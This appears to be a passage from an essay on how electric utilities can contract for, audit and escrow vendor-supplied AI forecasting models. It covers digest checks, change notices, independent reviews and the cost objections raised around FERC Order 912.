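Sixty days without the cloud gives enough time to arrange a replacement and run its 30-day trial. The test has to include a restart, because some software checks its licence online only when it starts. The weather feed can stay connected during the test, as long as it doesn't pass through the vendor.

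The data-use clause should also cover deletion. If the utility wants the vendor to delete its readings after training, the vendor should first return a fixed copy so the utility has the data for any later investigation.

The notice clause should define a change as any difference in the digest of the delivered files, so that the vendor can't dismiss an update as minor. The utility never sees the files of a cloud-hosted model, so the vendor could instead report the model's digest with each forecast, and the utility could submit the same 20 stored days every week and compare the answers. Different answers would show that something had changed, but the test could miss a change that affects only other kinds of day.

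The exit clause should let the utility keep using the last approved version of the model for six months after the contract ends. It should also require the vendor to hand over the public keys and statements needed to verify that version. Without them, the utility's servers might not load the model, even if it still works.

### How an auditor could test one version

Records are most convincing when an auditor can follow one change from start to finish. Suppose an auditor picks bundle a05d7c31, which the utility approved in May 2027. They would ask for the vendor's notice, the risk assessment, the log of the signature check, the test report and both approvals. The dates should be in a sensible order, and every document from the signature check onwards should contain the same digest.

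The auditor would then compute the digest of the model on the forecasting server. If the digest matched the approvals but not the test report, the utility would be running a version that nobody had tested. If all the records matched but the risk assessment was dated June, someone probably wrote it after the decision.

pv magazine reports that operators often restrict vendors' access but can't demonstrate it, because nobody kept the records. The registry and the servers can create most of the compliance evidence for a model automatically. Staff still have to write down why they accepted a risk, such as the unknown training data of the public base model.

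A failed check can be good evidence too. If the server rejected a damaged file in March and the log records who investigated and what they found, the auditor can see that the control works. A year without a failed check might mean that nothing went wrong or that the check was turned off.

### Objections about cost and secrecy

Vendors may object that proving where everything came from costs too much. Utilities made a similar objection in comments on Order 912. According to FERC, the IRC, a group of grid operators, warned that validating vendors' documents is difficult and could be prohibitively expensive. Public power utilities said they had limited influence over vendors and doubted how far they could rely on outside assessments. These arguments helped persuade FERC to drop the validation requirement.

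Customers can share the cost of an independent review. Suppose a review of the forecasting product costs $60,000 and the licence costs $100,000 a year. A utility paying for the review alone would spend the equivalent of 60% of its annual licence fee, but ten customers sharing it would pay $6,000 each. Some participants in the FERC proceeding proposed shared collections of vendor information for the same reason.

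Existing certificates could reduce the cost further. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, urged FERC to use them, and ISASecure, which runs a certification scheme for industrial products, argues that certification to the ISA/IEC 62443-4-1 standard can replace some vendor checks. Both have a commercial interest in this. Such a certificate is evidence that a vendor develops software carefully, but it doesn't establish which readings went into a particular model. The utility could accept it in place of a general security questionnaire and still require the provenance record.

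Small vendors need some flexibility, as the NERC procurement guideline recognises. A firm with three employees can sign its releases and record digests with free tools, but it may not be able to pay for a yearly audit. The utility could ask such a firm for a full record and an outside review only before a major change.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle, because a vendor's training data and cleaning methods may be most of what it has to sell. If a reviewer bound to secrecy examines them, the reviewer's signed statement to the utility should list the digests examined and the checks performed, because a reviewer who read only one document could also report "no problems found." The utility should also have a say in choosing the reviewer, since a vendor choosing alone could pick a lenient one.

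Escrow protects the utility if the vendor fails or stops cooperating. The vendor deposits the full-precision weights, the training and conversion code and the calibration file with a neutral company, which releases them to the utility under agreed conditions, such as the vendor's insolvency or the end of support. The contract could also require release if the vendor doesn't answer a question about tampering within ten days, although many vendors would resist this.

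An escrow deposit is useless if it contains the wrong files, so an independent laboratory should use re-derivation to check that the deposited weights produce the utility's 8-bit file. The vendor would disclose its secrets only to the laboratory and the escrow company. The deposit may still not be enough to retrain the model, because the vendor can't include other customers' readings.

A utility with little bargaining power may have to give up some of these terms. For the advisory forecast, it could let the vendor keep its training data secret as long as the vendor signs its releases, names its base model, reports faults and lets the model run without the vendor's cloud. These terms reveal few secrets and cost the vendor little. If the utility wants the model to control the battery, it should also insist on an outside review of the training data, and should not buy from a vendor that refuses.
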